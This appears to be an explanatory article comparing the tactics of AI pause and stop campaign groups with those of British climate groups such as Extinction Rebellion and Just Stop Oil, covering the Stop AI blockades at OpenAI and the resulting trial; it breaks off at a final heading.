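# Climate direct-action tactics in the movements to pause or stop AI

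## Who are the groups, and what is climate direct action?

Since 2023 a handful of campaign groups have demanded that governments halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, either temporarily or permanently. Their targets are the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of what the groups do is ordinary campaigning, such as small demonstrations outside offices, advertising and approaches to politicians. But activists have also blocked OpenAI's doors until police removed them, and others have gone on hunger strike outside AI companies. The style resembles British protest from around 2020, and UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) places Stop AI, the most confrontational of these groups, in the line of the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

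### Terms

Direct action is protest that tries to stop or obstruct an activity itself, for example by blocking a door, instead of only asking others to stop it. Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent law-breaking for a political end, usually with acceptance of arrest. An act can be civil disobedience without being direct action. Someone who throws soup at the glass over a van Gogh to protest oil breaks the law in public for a cause but doesn't obstruct the oil supply. Still, people often treat the two as the same thing. Atmos' *Is Extinction Rebellion Right To Move Beyond Disruptive Tactics?*, for instance, describes the group's key tactic as "non-violent civil disobedience, or direct action".

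Extinction Rebellion called its tactics "nonviolent direct action" and used the phrase loosely. In *Extinction Rebellion*, the sociologists Carvalho and Gardner list what it covered, including occupations, blockades, activists locking themselves to objects, banner drops, unauthorised demonstrations, and anything else activists knew could lead to mass arrest. Under the stricter definition above, much of this is civil disobedience and only loosely direct action, since blocking a bridge stops buses but doesn't change energy policy. The founders intended this. Earlier environmentalists had obstructed particular damaging projects, while Extinction Rebellion wanted large numbers of people to break the law in capital cities to get the attention of national governments.

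The radical flank of a movement is the part whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of the mainstream. The radical flank effect is the change this part causes in support for the moderate groups in the same cause. Suppose some parents want a pedestrian crossing outside a school. Most of them take a petition door to door, while a few sit down in the road. The effect is positive if the neighbours then sign more readily because the petitioners seem reasonable by comparison. If the neighbours decide that all the parents are a nuisance and turn the petitioners away too, the effect is negative. The neighbours' opinion of the crossing itself is separate and could move in the opposite direction.

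A "moderate" group here is one that uses conventional, lawful tactics, even if its demands are drastic. Law-abiding groups with drastic demands are common in the AI movement.

### The British climate groups

Extinction Rebellion began as a campaign of Rising Up!, a small network of experienced British activists that included Roger Hallam, Gail Bradbrook and Simon Bramwell. Most of their earlier campaigns had gone unnoticed. In December 2017 Hallam wrote the network a short strategy paper arguing that the full truth about climate change would frighten between 1 and 5 per cent of people enough to act. He accepted that most people might switch off on hearing it, as campaigners generally believed. The campaign, he argued, should ask those willing to act to break the law and, if necessary, go to prison.

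The founders also relied on the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who had found that movements have rarely failed when 3.5 per cent of the population took an active and sustained part. Carvalho and Gardner cite scholars who object that her cases came mostly from undemocratic countries, and that Extinction Rebellion treated a historical pattern as a law of nature.

At the end of October 2018, about 1,000 people gathered outside Parliament, heard a "Declaration of Rebellion" and blocked a major road. Police arrested fifteen people. In November, supporters blocked five bridges over the Thames. The group demanded that government and media tell the truth about the climate, that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025, and that a citizens' assembly help decide how.

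The group became widely known in April 2019, when activists occupied parts of central London for two weeks, including Oxford Circus, Waterloo Bridge and Marble Arch, and parked a pink boat in the middle of one of the city's busiest junctions. Police arrested more than a thousand people (Carvalho and Gardner cite data on 1,032 of them). Nearly three-quarters of the London participants had been on ten demonstrations or fewer, so the group was attracting many people beyond the usual activists. Simultaneous protests took place in at least 34 other countries. Within weeks, Parliament had declared a symbolic "climate emergency", as The New York Review of Books recounted in 2023. The timing suggests that the protests may have contributed, but it does not establish how much.

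A second wave in October 2019 was even larger. During it, activists made a serious misstep by climbing onto the roof of a London Underground train in a neighbourhood where many working-class people of colour live, which drew wide condemnation. The pandemic then stalled the movement. By June 2021 it had 1,165 local chapters in 79 countries, including 420 in the United Kingdom. The UK figure had dropped to 230 by May 2024.

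Newer groups took over the disruption. Insulate Britain blocked motorways in the autumn of 2021 to demand that the government pay to insulate homes. Just Stop Oil followed in February 2022, according to The Week's *Why Just Stop Oil finally stopped*, demanding that the government halt all new fossil fuel projects. Its supporters blocked the M25, London's orbital motorway, and targeted famous objects. Smithsonian Magazine's *Climate activists say they will stop throwing soup and halt disruptive protest* mentions soup on the glass over van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, hammers at the case around the Magna Carta and spray paint on Charles Darwin's grave. Extinction Rebellion aspired to have no leaders, but Just Stop Oil was openly run from the top down. Its activists tended to describe themselves as the radical flank of the climate movement.

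Extinction Rebellion's British arm, by contrast, announced on 31 December 2022, in a statement headlined *WE QUIT*, that it would "temporarily shift away from public disruption as a primary tactic" and put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". Activists from Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil were still serving jail terms at the time, according to The Conversation's *Extinction Rebellion says 'we quit'*.

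Extinction Rebellion first tried the new approach on a large scale in April 2023 with "The Big One", four days of lawful protest around Parliament. More than 150 organisations signed up, including Greenpeace, whose London offices Extinction Rebellion had occupied in 2018, bringing cake and flowers and accusing it of complicity. The organisers had hoped for 100,000 people and estimated that over 60,000 came. Big Issue's *Not a single arrest made during Extinction Rebellion's four-day The Big One* reports that the police arrested nobody. The change brought allies and a respectable crowd, but it does not seem to have improved press coverage. Carvalho and Gardner point to a content analysis of British newspapers that found coverage no more favourable after the shift.

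At The Big One, the reporter for The New York Review of Books suggested to Clare Farrell, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, that Just Stop Oil had made her group look more reasonable. She said only that the landscape was shifting. A Just Stop Oil activist was blunter, saying that Greenpeace had once been the radical flank, then Extinction Rebellion, and that his own group would probably be replaced too. Which group counts as radical depends on which other groups are protesting, so the radical flank is harder to study than its definition suggests.

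Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it was ending its protests, or "hanging up the hi vis". It said its first demand, an end to new oil and gas, had become government policy. It held what it said was its last protest on 26 April. By its own count, the campaign led to more than 3,000 arrests, with more than 1,000 people sent to trial and more than 100 to prison. An appeal court reduced Hallam's five-year sentence for the M25 disruption to four years, according to AEJ UK's *Just Stop Oil stops?* (2025).

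Just Stop Oil came out of retirement after 17 months. On 2 September 2026, after the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had raised the possibility of more North Sea drilling, around 60 activists blocked the road outside Parliament and some glued themselves to it, according to Huck's *Just Stop Oil holds first protest in 17 months* (2026). News' *Just Stop Oil returns to streets with protest outside UK Parliament* (2026) reports that police had counted 47 arrests by late afternoon, while the group claimed at least 60. The victory that the group gave as its reason for stopping looks less secure than it did in 2025, and the group now wants to end all extraction, not just new licences.

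### The AI groups

The AI groups campaign because they think advanced AI could kill everyone. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, and then superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Stop AI argues in its published proposal that no experiment could show that such a system will never want something incompatible with human survival, and that humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction. It also expects the last steps to be fast, because once AI can design new AI better than the best human researchers, each system can build a stronger successor (recursive self-improvement). Stop AI believes nobody could turn off the final system. The usual reply is alignment, research that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In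 a TIME article, Barten and PauseAI founder Meindertsma give three reasons why alignment may not be enough: it has advanced more slowly than AI itself, nobody has settled which values to build in, and one friendly system would not necessarily stop an unfriendly one. They also cite the hundreds of scientists and industry leaders who put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

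Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 and leads its international group, which coordinates a network of local organisations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published in November 2025, names the American and British organisations as the most prominent. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads the British one. The idea for PauseAI came from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Membership numbers are hard to find for any of the AI groups, but Transformer describes PauseAI's protests as small.

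What PauseAI wants is a conditional pause. In its proposal of October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asks for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". A system counts as more powerful if it meets any one of these tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
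- its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary sums of computing
- its developers can expect it to outperform GPT-4

All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty to this effect, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and releases. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. PauseAI also wants individual countries, especially the United States, to act immediately, though it concedes that none will pause for long unless the others do.

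The proposed pause is stricter than the word "pause" suggests. The frontier labs passed GPT-4 long ago, so the 2024 wording would stop their main line of work. PauseAI also says that if nobody can solve alignment, the world should never allow such training, which would make the pause permanent.

PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, makes the same basic demand. Elmore is a former animal welfare activist with a background in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies much of the funding for AI safety. She has grown increasingly critical of it. PauseAI US has publicly committed to nonviolence and to following the law, and says it has never worked with Stop AI. PauseAI's leadership also refused to let members carry out illegal actions, and Stop AI says this is why it exists. PauseAI and PauseAI US are therefore moderate in their tactics, but their demand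 is not moderate, at least compared with the older AI safety movement, which has mostly preferred to work with labs and governments from the inside.

Stop AI was founded in 2024. Transformer names Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter as its founders, and a Stop AI press release (2025) adds Derek Allen. The group wants governments to ban AGI permanently, shut down all work on general-purpose models, destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4, disband the companies that build them, and prohibit AI-generated images, video, audio and text. The ban would stay in place whatever safety research found, because Stop AI believes that lasting safety is impossible to prove. It also proposes a new US federal agency whose members must believe that AGI cannot be controlled.

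One of Stop AI's proposed limits on training neural networks is probably a mistake. The group would start with a limit of 10^25 operations, roughly what it says GPT-4 needed, and later lower it to 10^12. It compares the second figure to IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, but Watson's rating is a speed, in operations per second, while the first limit is a total. If 10^12 is also a total, an ordinary laptop could reach it within minutes, and the rule would forbid nearly every existing neural network. That may not be what Stop AI intends, since it says elsewhere that it does not necessarily want to ban all AI.

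Stop AI takes the opposite position from PauseAI on breaking the law. It promises never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does, but it treats arrest as part of its method. In October 2024 one of its organisers announced in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that members would block the company's gate and return after each release until a court held them in custody before trial. Stop AI thinks a small group could halt AGI by doing this often enough at offices and data centres, and argues that a criminal record hardly matters if everyone is going to die. The number of arrests so far has been tiny by climate standards. A blockade of OpenAI's doors in February 2025 ended with three, including Reichstadter's, compared with more than a thousand in Extinction Rebellion's April fortnight.

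ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI company Conjecture, also dates from 2023. It shares the fear of extinction but holds no demonstrations. It lobbies politicians, buys advertising, and once flew a blimp over an international AI summit. Its best-known success is a statement on extinction risk signed by British MPs and peers.

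## What did the AI groups take from the climate groups, and what did they refuse?

A Stop AI blockade that looks like a Just Stop Oil blockade is weak evidence that Stop AI borrowed the tactic, because people sat in doorways and waited for the police long before anyone protested about the climate. Better evidence would be activists who worked in both movements, one group citing or training the other, or an explicit statement by the people involved. Some of this evidence exists for Stop AI, mostly in its own writing. PauseAI also learned from the climate movement, including what to avoid.

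The idea of copying the climate groups predates Stop AI. Evidently not long after the open letter of March 2023, Alistair asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Alistair's Shortform*, why nobody was taking direct action to pause AI. He listed tactics drawn mostly from the British climate movement, including slow marches, roadblocks, occupations of AI offices and sabotage of computing infrastructure. He thought AI might be an easier target than fossil fuels because fewer companies build it and the world has less to lose by stopping. Nothing connects this post to Stop AI's founders, but they later acted on the same reasoning.

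### Hallam's theory of change

Much of that reasoning goes back to Roger Hallam. Roger Hallam's website credits him with founding Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil as well as Extinction Rebellion. He left university in his twenties to join the peace movement, farmed in Wales for decades, lost £100,000 worth of crops to extreme rain and then became a researcher at King's College London. He starts from the view that governments can ignore petitions and marches at no cost. His alternative has five steps:

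1. Large numbers of people break the law without violence, preferably in the capital and for days on end, so that ordinary business stops.
2. They stay put and let the police arrest them. The government must then either tolerate the disruption or lock up a great many peaceful people.
3. The arrests bring press coverage that a lawful march would not get.
4. Some of the public come to sympathise, because people who accept prison for a cause seem to mean it and harsh treatment of them looks unjust.
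5. The government makes concessions, since this has become cheaper than continuing the arrests.

Arrest has two purposes for activists. Carvalho and Gardner describe mass arrest as a way to pressure the state, and they also cite research that treats punishment as a platform from which activists can speak. Pressuring the state this way needs thousands of people, but a handful can use punishment as a platform.

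The doubtful step is from attention to sympathy, since people who notice a roadblock may resent it. According to one PauseAI supporter's summary of his lecture series *Designing the Revolution*, Hallam argues that a bystander who says "I agree with the cause but I can't stand their methods" has approved of the cause, and that this is the only approval that counts. But the bystander may have agreed with the cause already, and may agree with it less after being delayed for an hour.

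Hallam also wanted protest to be enjoyable. He wrote in 2019 that most people respond to what is "cultural and celebratory rather than political and solemn", which is why there was a pink boat. Stop AI did not adopt this approach, and one of its early chants was "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die".

Hallam has since changed direction himself. In *Who Will Lead the Future?*, an interview held after his release from prison, the interviewer said he was now writing about moving from civil disobedience campaigns to building a mass movement.

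### The 3.5% rule

Extinction Rebellion took its estimate of how many people a movement needs from Erica Chenoweth, who with Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The campaigns had very large aims, such as toppling a government, expelling an occupying power or seceding from a state. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population actively took part at its peak. In the United States today, that would be around 12 million people.

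Chenoweth has since warned against using the figure as a target. It describes past campaigns and does not predict the outcome of future ones. Later checks found two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, where movements passed the threshold and still lost. Most successful movements never reached it. A very large crowd may also be a sign that a movement has already won over much of the country, in which case assembling the crowd without that support would not produce the same result. And the campaigns were trying to remove governments, so they offer little evidence about how to get a particular law from a government that stays in office.

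Stop AI adopts the figure anyway. Its plan, which it calls "very simple", is to use civil disobedience and ordinary protest to reach 3.5 per cent of the population, at which point "we can stop AI development". Its proposal acknowledges that the research is about overthrowing tyrannical governments, but calls the US government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI. The group adds that it uses the figure only to show the power of peaceful protest and would prefer amicable relations with officials. After succeeding in the United States, Stop AI would help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully. Those countries are closer to Chenoweth's cases, though the group says it is still trying to establish contacts there.

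Stop AI thinks the 3.5 per cent target is realistic because 63 per cent of Americans said in a 2023 poll that regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. But the target refers to people who turn up repeatedly and at some risk, which is much harder than answering a poll. When announcing the group's first blockade, one of its organisers acknowledged that most Americans probably did not feel strongly about the matter yet. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* describes the group as mostly a few people who once shared a house in West Oakland.

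### What Stop AI copied

The clearest borrowing is the blockade, and Stop AI states the link more plainly than activists usually do. In its proposal, the group names Just Stop Oil, lists roadblocks and barricades at company entrances among that movement's methods, and says these are tactics "which we also use". Stop AI argues that they work because Just Stop Oil won its demand for no new oil and gas licences with far less than 1 per cent of the British population. The published version of the proposal quotes a remark from November 2024, so it is later than the first blockade Stop AI announced, and the group might have chosen the tactic before it found the precedent.

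The example is poor evidence that blockades work. British licensing policy changed after Labour, whose manifesto promised no new licences, won the general election of July 2024. Stop AI does not try to separate the effect of the roadblocks from that of the election. It is also unclear why the group needs 3.5 per cent if, as the example implies, far less than 1 per cent is enough, or how either figure fits its belief that a small group could succeed.

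Stop AI addresses its demands to governments, as Extinction Rebellion did, but it blocks the doors of the company whose work it wants to end. This choice of target makes it closer to the older environmentalists than to Extinction Rebellion, and makes its blockades direct action in the strict sense.

The plan to use the courts also has a documented link to climate activism. The organiser who announced the blockade of 21 October 2024 expected the repeated arrests to lead to a trial, where members would plead necessity, the defence that a crime was justified because it was needed to prevent a greater, imminent harm. According to the announcement, climate activists had used this defence "with mixed results". The group thought that if the defence succeeded, members might be free to block AI offices and data centres as often as they liked, or at least to keep blocking OpenAI until the company stopped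 causing harm. In the meantime, the arrests would signal to worried members of the public that they could act too.

The legal part of this has two problems. A jury's acquittal settles only the case in front of it, so a win would not have made the next blockade legal. The defence also requires the harm to be imminent, which is hard to show for a group whose main fear is extinction. The organiser put the long-run risk of extinction above 99 per cent, but a high long-run risk does not make the harm imminent, and the organiser dismissed the idea that AGI could arrive within a year. Perhaps for this reason, the announcement based the defence on harms that it said OpenAI was already causing, such as disinformation and deepfakes, and promised testimony about more than extinction.

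The trial could be useful to Stop AI even if it ended in a conviction. The group told KQED that the trial would be the first time "a jury of normal people" had considered the threat of extinction from AI. The jury convicted the defendant, Stop AI organiser Wynd Kaufmyn, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

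Stop AI also treats arrest as a chance to be heard. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that before one demonstration the group announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of OpenAI's doors. Police arrested three. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Kaufmyn was ready to go to jail if it helped to spread the group's warnings. This is only half of Hallam's theory, which also calls for enough arrests to strain the police. Three arrests don't do that, and repeatedly arresting the same few people is a weak substitute for arresting a crowd. The organiser seems to have understood this, describing a small blockade as "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and saying that stopping AI would take many communities acting together.

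Stop AI's use of arrest is harder to trace to climate activists in particular, because the group also consulted Gene Sharp's *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, a 1973 catalogue of protest techniques that includes sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment".

The AI groups' language of emergency resembles that of the climate groups, but they mostly didn't take it from them. Extinction Rebellion got its own from a loose network of activists and psychologists, mainly in Australia and the United States, who were tired of hearing that campaigners should avoid frightening people and talk about green jobs. Carvalho and Gardner interviewed an Australian who had given a talk called *Don't Mention the Emergency*, after which Gail Bradbrook called to ask whether her new group could use it. Some people did want the AI movement to follow this example. Transformer's *Will AI safety become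 a mass movement?* quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who in 2023 recommended learning from what worked for climate activists, "basically panic, lobbying, and outrage". But well before Extinction Rebellion existed, researchers were warning that AI might kill everyone, so Stop AI didn't need to learn the claim from climate activists.

Climate activists also have more scientific support for their warnings than AI activists do. A reader of Stop AI's October announcement complained that the group had printed its figure of more than 99 per cent in bold, although the expert surveys it cited gave 14 to 30 per cent. The reader said people would dismiss the group as cranks. Another reader answered that the public rarely checks what experts think, and that Extinction Rebellion had done well without expert support for the claim that climate change will wipe out humanity. They may both be right, because a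 claim can attract followers to a group and also make scientists and officials trust it less.

Stop AI later became less sure about using fear to get people to act. According to UnHerd, Matthew Hall, whom members elected leader in October 2025, said that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Hallam had conceded this in 2017, but he was willing to lose most people if a small minority became frightened enough to act, while Hall wanted the others as well.

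Stop AI left out Extinction Rebellion's demand for a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and recommend policy. The federal agency it proposes is almost the reverse, since the agency's members would have to agree beforehand that nobody can control AGI. The nearest thing to an assembly in Stop AI's programme is a vote within each profession on whether to ban an AI tool that threatens jobs. A looser version of the assembly idea returned in 2026 with Pull the Plug, a British group promoted by Hallam that wants ordinary people to have a say over AI.

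The evidence of training dates from early 2026, when Kaufmyn told UnHerd that some members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring Stop AI. She was talking about Stop AI's internal culture after a bad autumn, and Extinction Rebellion is known for what it calls "regenerative culture", meaning that activists look after one another. The mentoring came a year after the February 2025 blockade, so it cannot explain that action.

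### Older models

Guido Reichstadter is the best example of a person who links the two movements. He went on hunger strike over climate change in Miami in April 2022, but climate was only one of his causes. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, and posted a video from there telling viewers that "civil resistance works" and that they should learn about it. Democracy Now! describes him as a former Marine who left the service after refusing to deploy to Iraq in 2003. In 2026 he spent more than five days on a bridge to protest the war on Iran and the unchecked growth of AI. He seems to have settled on a method years ago and to apply it to whatever cause he thinks is most urgent.

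Kaufmyn's background is even further from the British climate groups. She moved to Berkeley as a graduate student, attracted by its radical politics and what was left of the Free Speech Movement, and she met Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner at a protest in support of Palestine. AI angers her because corporations are "running the world". Another activist who worked with Kirchner had protested against nuclear proliferation as a young woman. Sitting in front of a door was already a familiar tactic to these people.

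Others in the AI movement draw on different examples. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, told Transformer that Gandhi had inspired him. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK looks to the campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support. That campaign took twenty years, from the founding of its committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807, which is longer than people who expect AGI soon think they have.

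Suffragettes and civil rights activists also used arrest to campaign, and Extinction Rebellion openly drew on Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Alistair's post quotes King too, on creating enough tension that a community has to confront an issue. So when Stop AI and Extinction Rebellion use similar tactics, both may have taken them from these earlier movements. For the blockade and the necessity defence, though, Stop AI itself cites climate activists.

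### Why PauseAI stays within the law

PauseAI's rules resemble Extinction Rebellion's on how to treat people but differ on obeying the law. Extinction Rebellion's *The Rebel Agreement* (2019) asks activists to respect everyone, including the police, and to avoid physical and verbal violence. PauseAI's code of conduct for protesters asks for the same things. But Extinction Rebellion also tells its activists not to hide from the legal consequences of their actions, which assumes they will face some. PauseAI tells its protesters to comply with the law and follow police instructions, unless these conflict with their rights or safety. It also counts property damage as violence, so its rules would forbid Just Stop Oil's use of hammers and spray paint.

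PauseAI US is stricter still. It plans protests with the authorities and the building's security staff, according to a November 2025 statement reposted with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Organisers check every sign and reject some, for instance if a picture of blood might suggest violence. A volunteer is assigned to make sure nobody blocks the pavement.

The main reason for all this is credibility. In its statement of values, PauseAI says that because people often dismiss its concerns as crazy, "we need to be extra careful to not look crazy", and it encourages members to mention their technical backgrounds. Arrests would not help with that. PauseAI also wants to stay out of party politics. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that climate change had become a partisan issue in the United States and that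 the AI movement must avoid this "at all costs". He also learned from climate campaigning that activists should not trust an industry or let it set the narrative, and he objects to safety advocates who regard some AI companies as the good guys. PauseAI has therefore also drawn on the climate movement, but for strategy rather than lawbreaking.

In the replies to Alistair's post, one commenter made a more general case against blockades, citing the risk of the unilateralist's curse. If a hundred people each consider blocking OpenAI's doors and ninety-five conclude that it would do harm, the five most optimistic will do it anyway, because they don't need anyone's permission, and the whole movement bears the consequences. The commenter worried that OpenAI's engineers might turn against safety work, or that the public might come to associate it with killer robots. He argued that fossil fuel protests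 carry less of this risk because experts already agree that more carbon dioxide is bad, and one more protest will not shape how people see the cause, whereas early AI protests might. He added that even incompetent climate policy often cuts emissions somewhat, while incompetent AI policy might not help at all. Alistair replied that one need not believe in extinction to want a moratorium, and that the risk of incompetent policy was an argument for competent policy, not for having none.

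PauseAI's caution makes its protests easy to ignore. Trazzi had been to one and found it small and brief. He told Transformer that companies feel pressure from people who come every day and are "actually being annoying". His own hunger strike did this without blocking anyone's way, so a protest can be much more insistent than PauseAI's and still be legal. Stop AI's founders wanted to go further than that.

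### The split

Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI. Before Stop AI existed, Kirchner ran social media accounts and organised protests under the name "No AGI". On 12 February 2024, he and PauseAI US held a protest outside OpenAI in San Francisco. PauseAI US did most of the organising and says the event followed its usual rules. The two men wanted to do more, including chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, but PauseAI's leaders would not allow it.

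Holly Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, how founders Kirchner and Reichstadter left PauseAI: "I kicked them out." The founders' side is less well documented. UnHerd, whose reporter went hiking with Reichstadter, says that he and Kirchner bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI forbids, and that this led to a new group. It does not mention an expulsion. In a 2024 press release quoted by WIRED, Kirchner said that PauseAI might seem radical to "AI people and techies" but not to the general public, and that the same was true of stopping AGI altogether.

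Both sides agree about the cause, so the only open question is whether the founders left voluntarily or were forced out. Elmore's account is more specific, but she had a reason to stress it. She was speaking days after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, which had led reporters to ask her about both groups. It is also unclear whether Reichstadter left Stop AI voluntarily. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025, while UnHerd reports that he left that August amid internal disputes.

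## What happened when activists blockaded AI companies and went to court?

### The blockades at OpenAI

Stop AI held at least three blockades at OpenAI offices in September and October 2024. According to the group's notice for an early court date, it blocked the road in front of OpenAI's building at 1515 Third Street in San Francisco on 12 September, and the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street, on 24 September. It returned to Florida Street in October for a blockade it had announced for the 21st. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were to stand trial for all three on 6 January 2025, though the group expected a postponement. The notice does not give the exact charges or the length of each blockade. The January trial evidently never took place, because Gazetteer SF describes a defendant in 2026 as the first Stop AI member to be tried in the city.

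The fourth blockade, on Saturday 22 February 2025, is much better documented. Stop AI had advertised it as a "legal protest" from 2 to 4 p.m. about the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The county medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. The event page lists 75 people as having attended, but Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* puts the crowd at about 35.

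Reichstadter told the crowd that they had "the right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, according to KQED. He then locked a steel chain through the front door handles. He and others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, sat down in front. OpenAI called emergency services. The San Francisco District Attorney says officers told the protesters they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and police arrested three people and cut the chain.

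Accounts of the Saturday afternoon blockade at OpenAI differ. Levy writes in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* that three protesters chained themselves to the doors to stop employees from getting to work. KQED, whose reporter photographed the scene, and the prosecutor both describe a chain on the doors with people sitting in front of it. KQED also notes that the offices were closed that day, so the chain obstructed very little. The blockade took the form of direct action, but its practical effect was closer to that of a demonstration. The defendants later readily admitted that they had prevented business at OpenAI, which arguably overstated the blockade's effect.

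The students who occupied OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 may have interrupted more work. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they stayed for two hours on a Monday before police removed 13 of them.

### The long wait for a trial

Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn became co-defendants and treated the case as part of the campaign. On 3 November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was speaking with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at a San Francisco theatre when a member of the activists' defence team walked onto the stage and served Altman with a subpoena to testify. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, identifies the server as an attorney from the city's Public Defender's Office. The subpoena made national news, which three blockades in 2024 had not obviously done.

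Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial, and in December the court quashed the subpoena. When her trial opened, Kaufmyn said her lawyers hoped to issue it again, but the published accounts of the trial don't mention any testimony from Altman.

Kirchner, who by then faced allegations of violence, did not turn up to the November hearing, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. She moved the trial to 5 December. On 3 December Reichstadter announced on X that he would continue to protest at OpenAI, and the next day police arrested him outside its headquarters for allegedly breaching an order to stay away. He was in jail without bond when the trial was due to begin, and the court postponed it again, to 29 January.

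*Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* set out the activists' aim of being held before trial. About fourteen months later, the court held one man.

When the trial opened in 2026, Kaufmyn was the only remaining defendant. Nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner since he disappeared. Reichstadter was free and spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference on the steps of City Hall, but it is unclear how his charges ended. About 20 supporters came, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn blamed the low turnout on short notice, since the court had ordered her to appear only the previous Thursday.

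### Verdict and sentence

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. The defence called Stuart Russell, a professor at UC Berkeley and one of the best-known researchers to warn about advanced AI. According to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*, Russell told the jury how hard it would be to guarantee that future systems are safe.

Russell had been less free to say so a few weeks earlier in Oakland, where Elon Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly betraying its founding purpose as a charity. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the federal judge barred him from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe". She told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Russell had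 more room to discuss those risks in the trespass case over a padlock because a necessity defence depends on whether there was a danger, while Musk's claim depended on what OpenAI had promised.

Stop AI had said that its trial would be the first in which ordinary jurors were asked about extinction. The Oakland jury heard about it earlier, when Musk worked the subject into his testimony, but did not have to decide anything about it.

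Kaufmyn's jury found her guilty on all four counts. The first was interfering with a business, and the second was trespassing in order to do so. The other two were unlawful assembly and failing to leave a riot when told to. All are misdemeanours, the less serious class of American crime. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the first count, leaving three convictions. According to Mishaan, the judge cited "first amendment issues".

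Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days, of which she would serve seven because each day in custody counts as two. The court also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said she would challenge the stay-away order. Kaufmyn went to jail on 14 August.

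Democracy Now! said she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting the development of AI. That is true only if "jailed" means sentenced to jail after a conviction, since Reichstadter had already been in a cell the previous December. She had also been jailed briefly before, for protests about nuclear disarmament and international conflicts, according to NDTV, which drew on a report in the Guardian.

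District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". In its account of the evidence, her office didn't explain whom a chained door on a closed office endangered, though chaining any exit is a fire risk if somebody is inside. A better argument for the prosecution is that police offered the protesters a place a few feet away where they could have said the same things to the same people. The state was therefore punishing their refusal to move rather than the protest itself. On this view, a court that excused Kaufmyn because her cause was important would have to judge the importance of every cause, including those of people who chain the doors of abortion clinics.

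Kaufmyn's supporters think jailing her was disproportionate. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash*, condemned the imprisonment on behalf of a human rights group and asked the authorities not to punish peaceful activists excessively. But Kaufmyn was treated fairly leniently by the standards of her prosecutor, Jenkins. 48 Hills' *Jenkins sends a Trump-like message with bridge protester trial* attacks Jenkins for trying peaceful bridge protesters on felony charges, which it says no San Francisco district attorney had done before.

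### Did the jury consider necessity?

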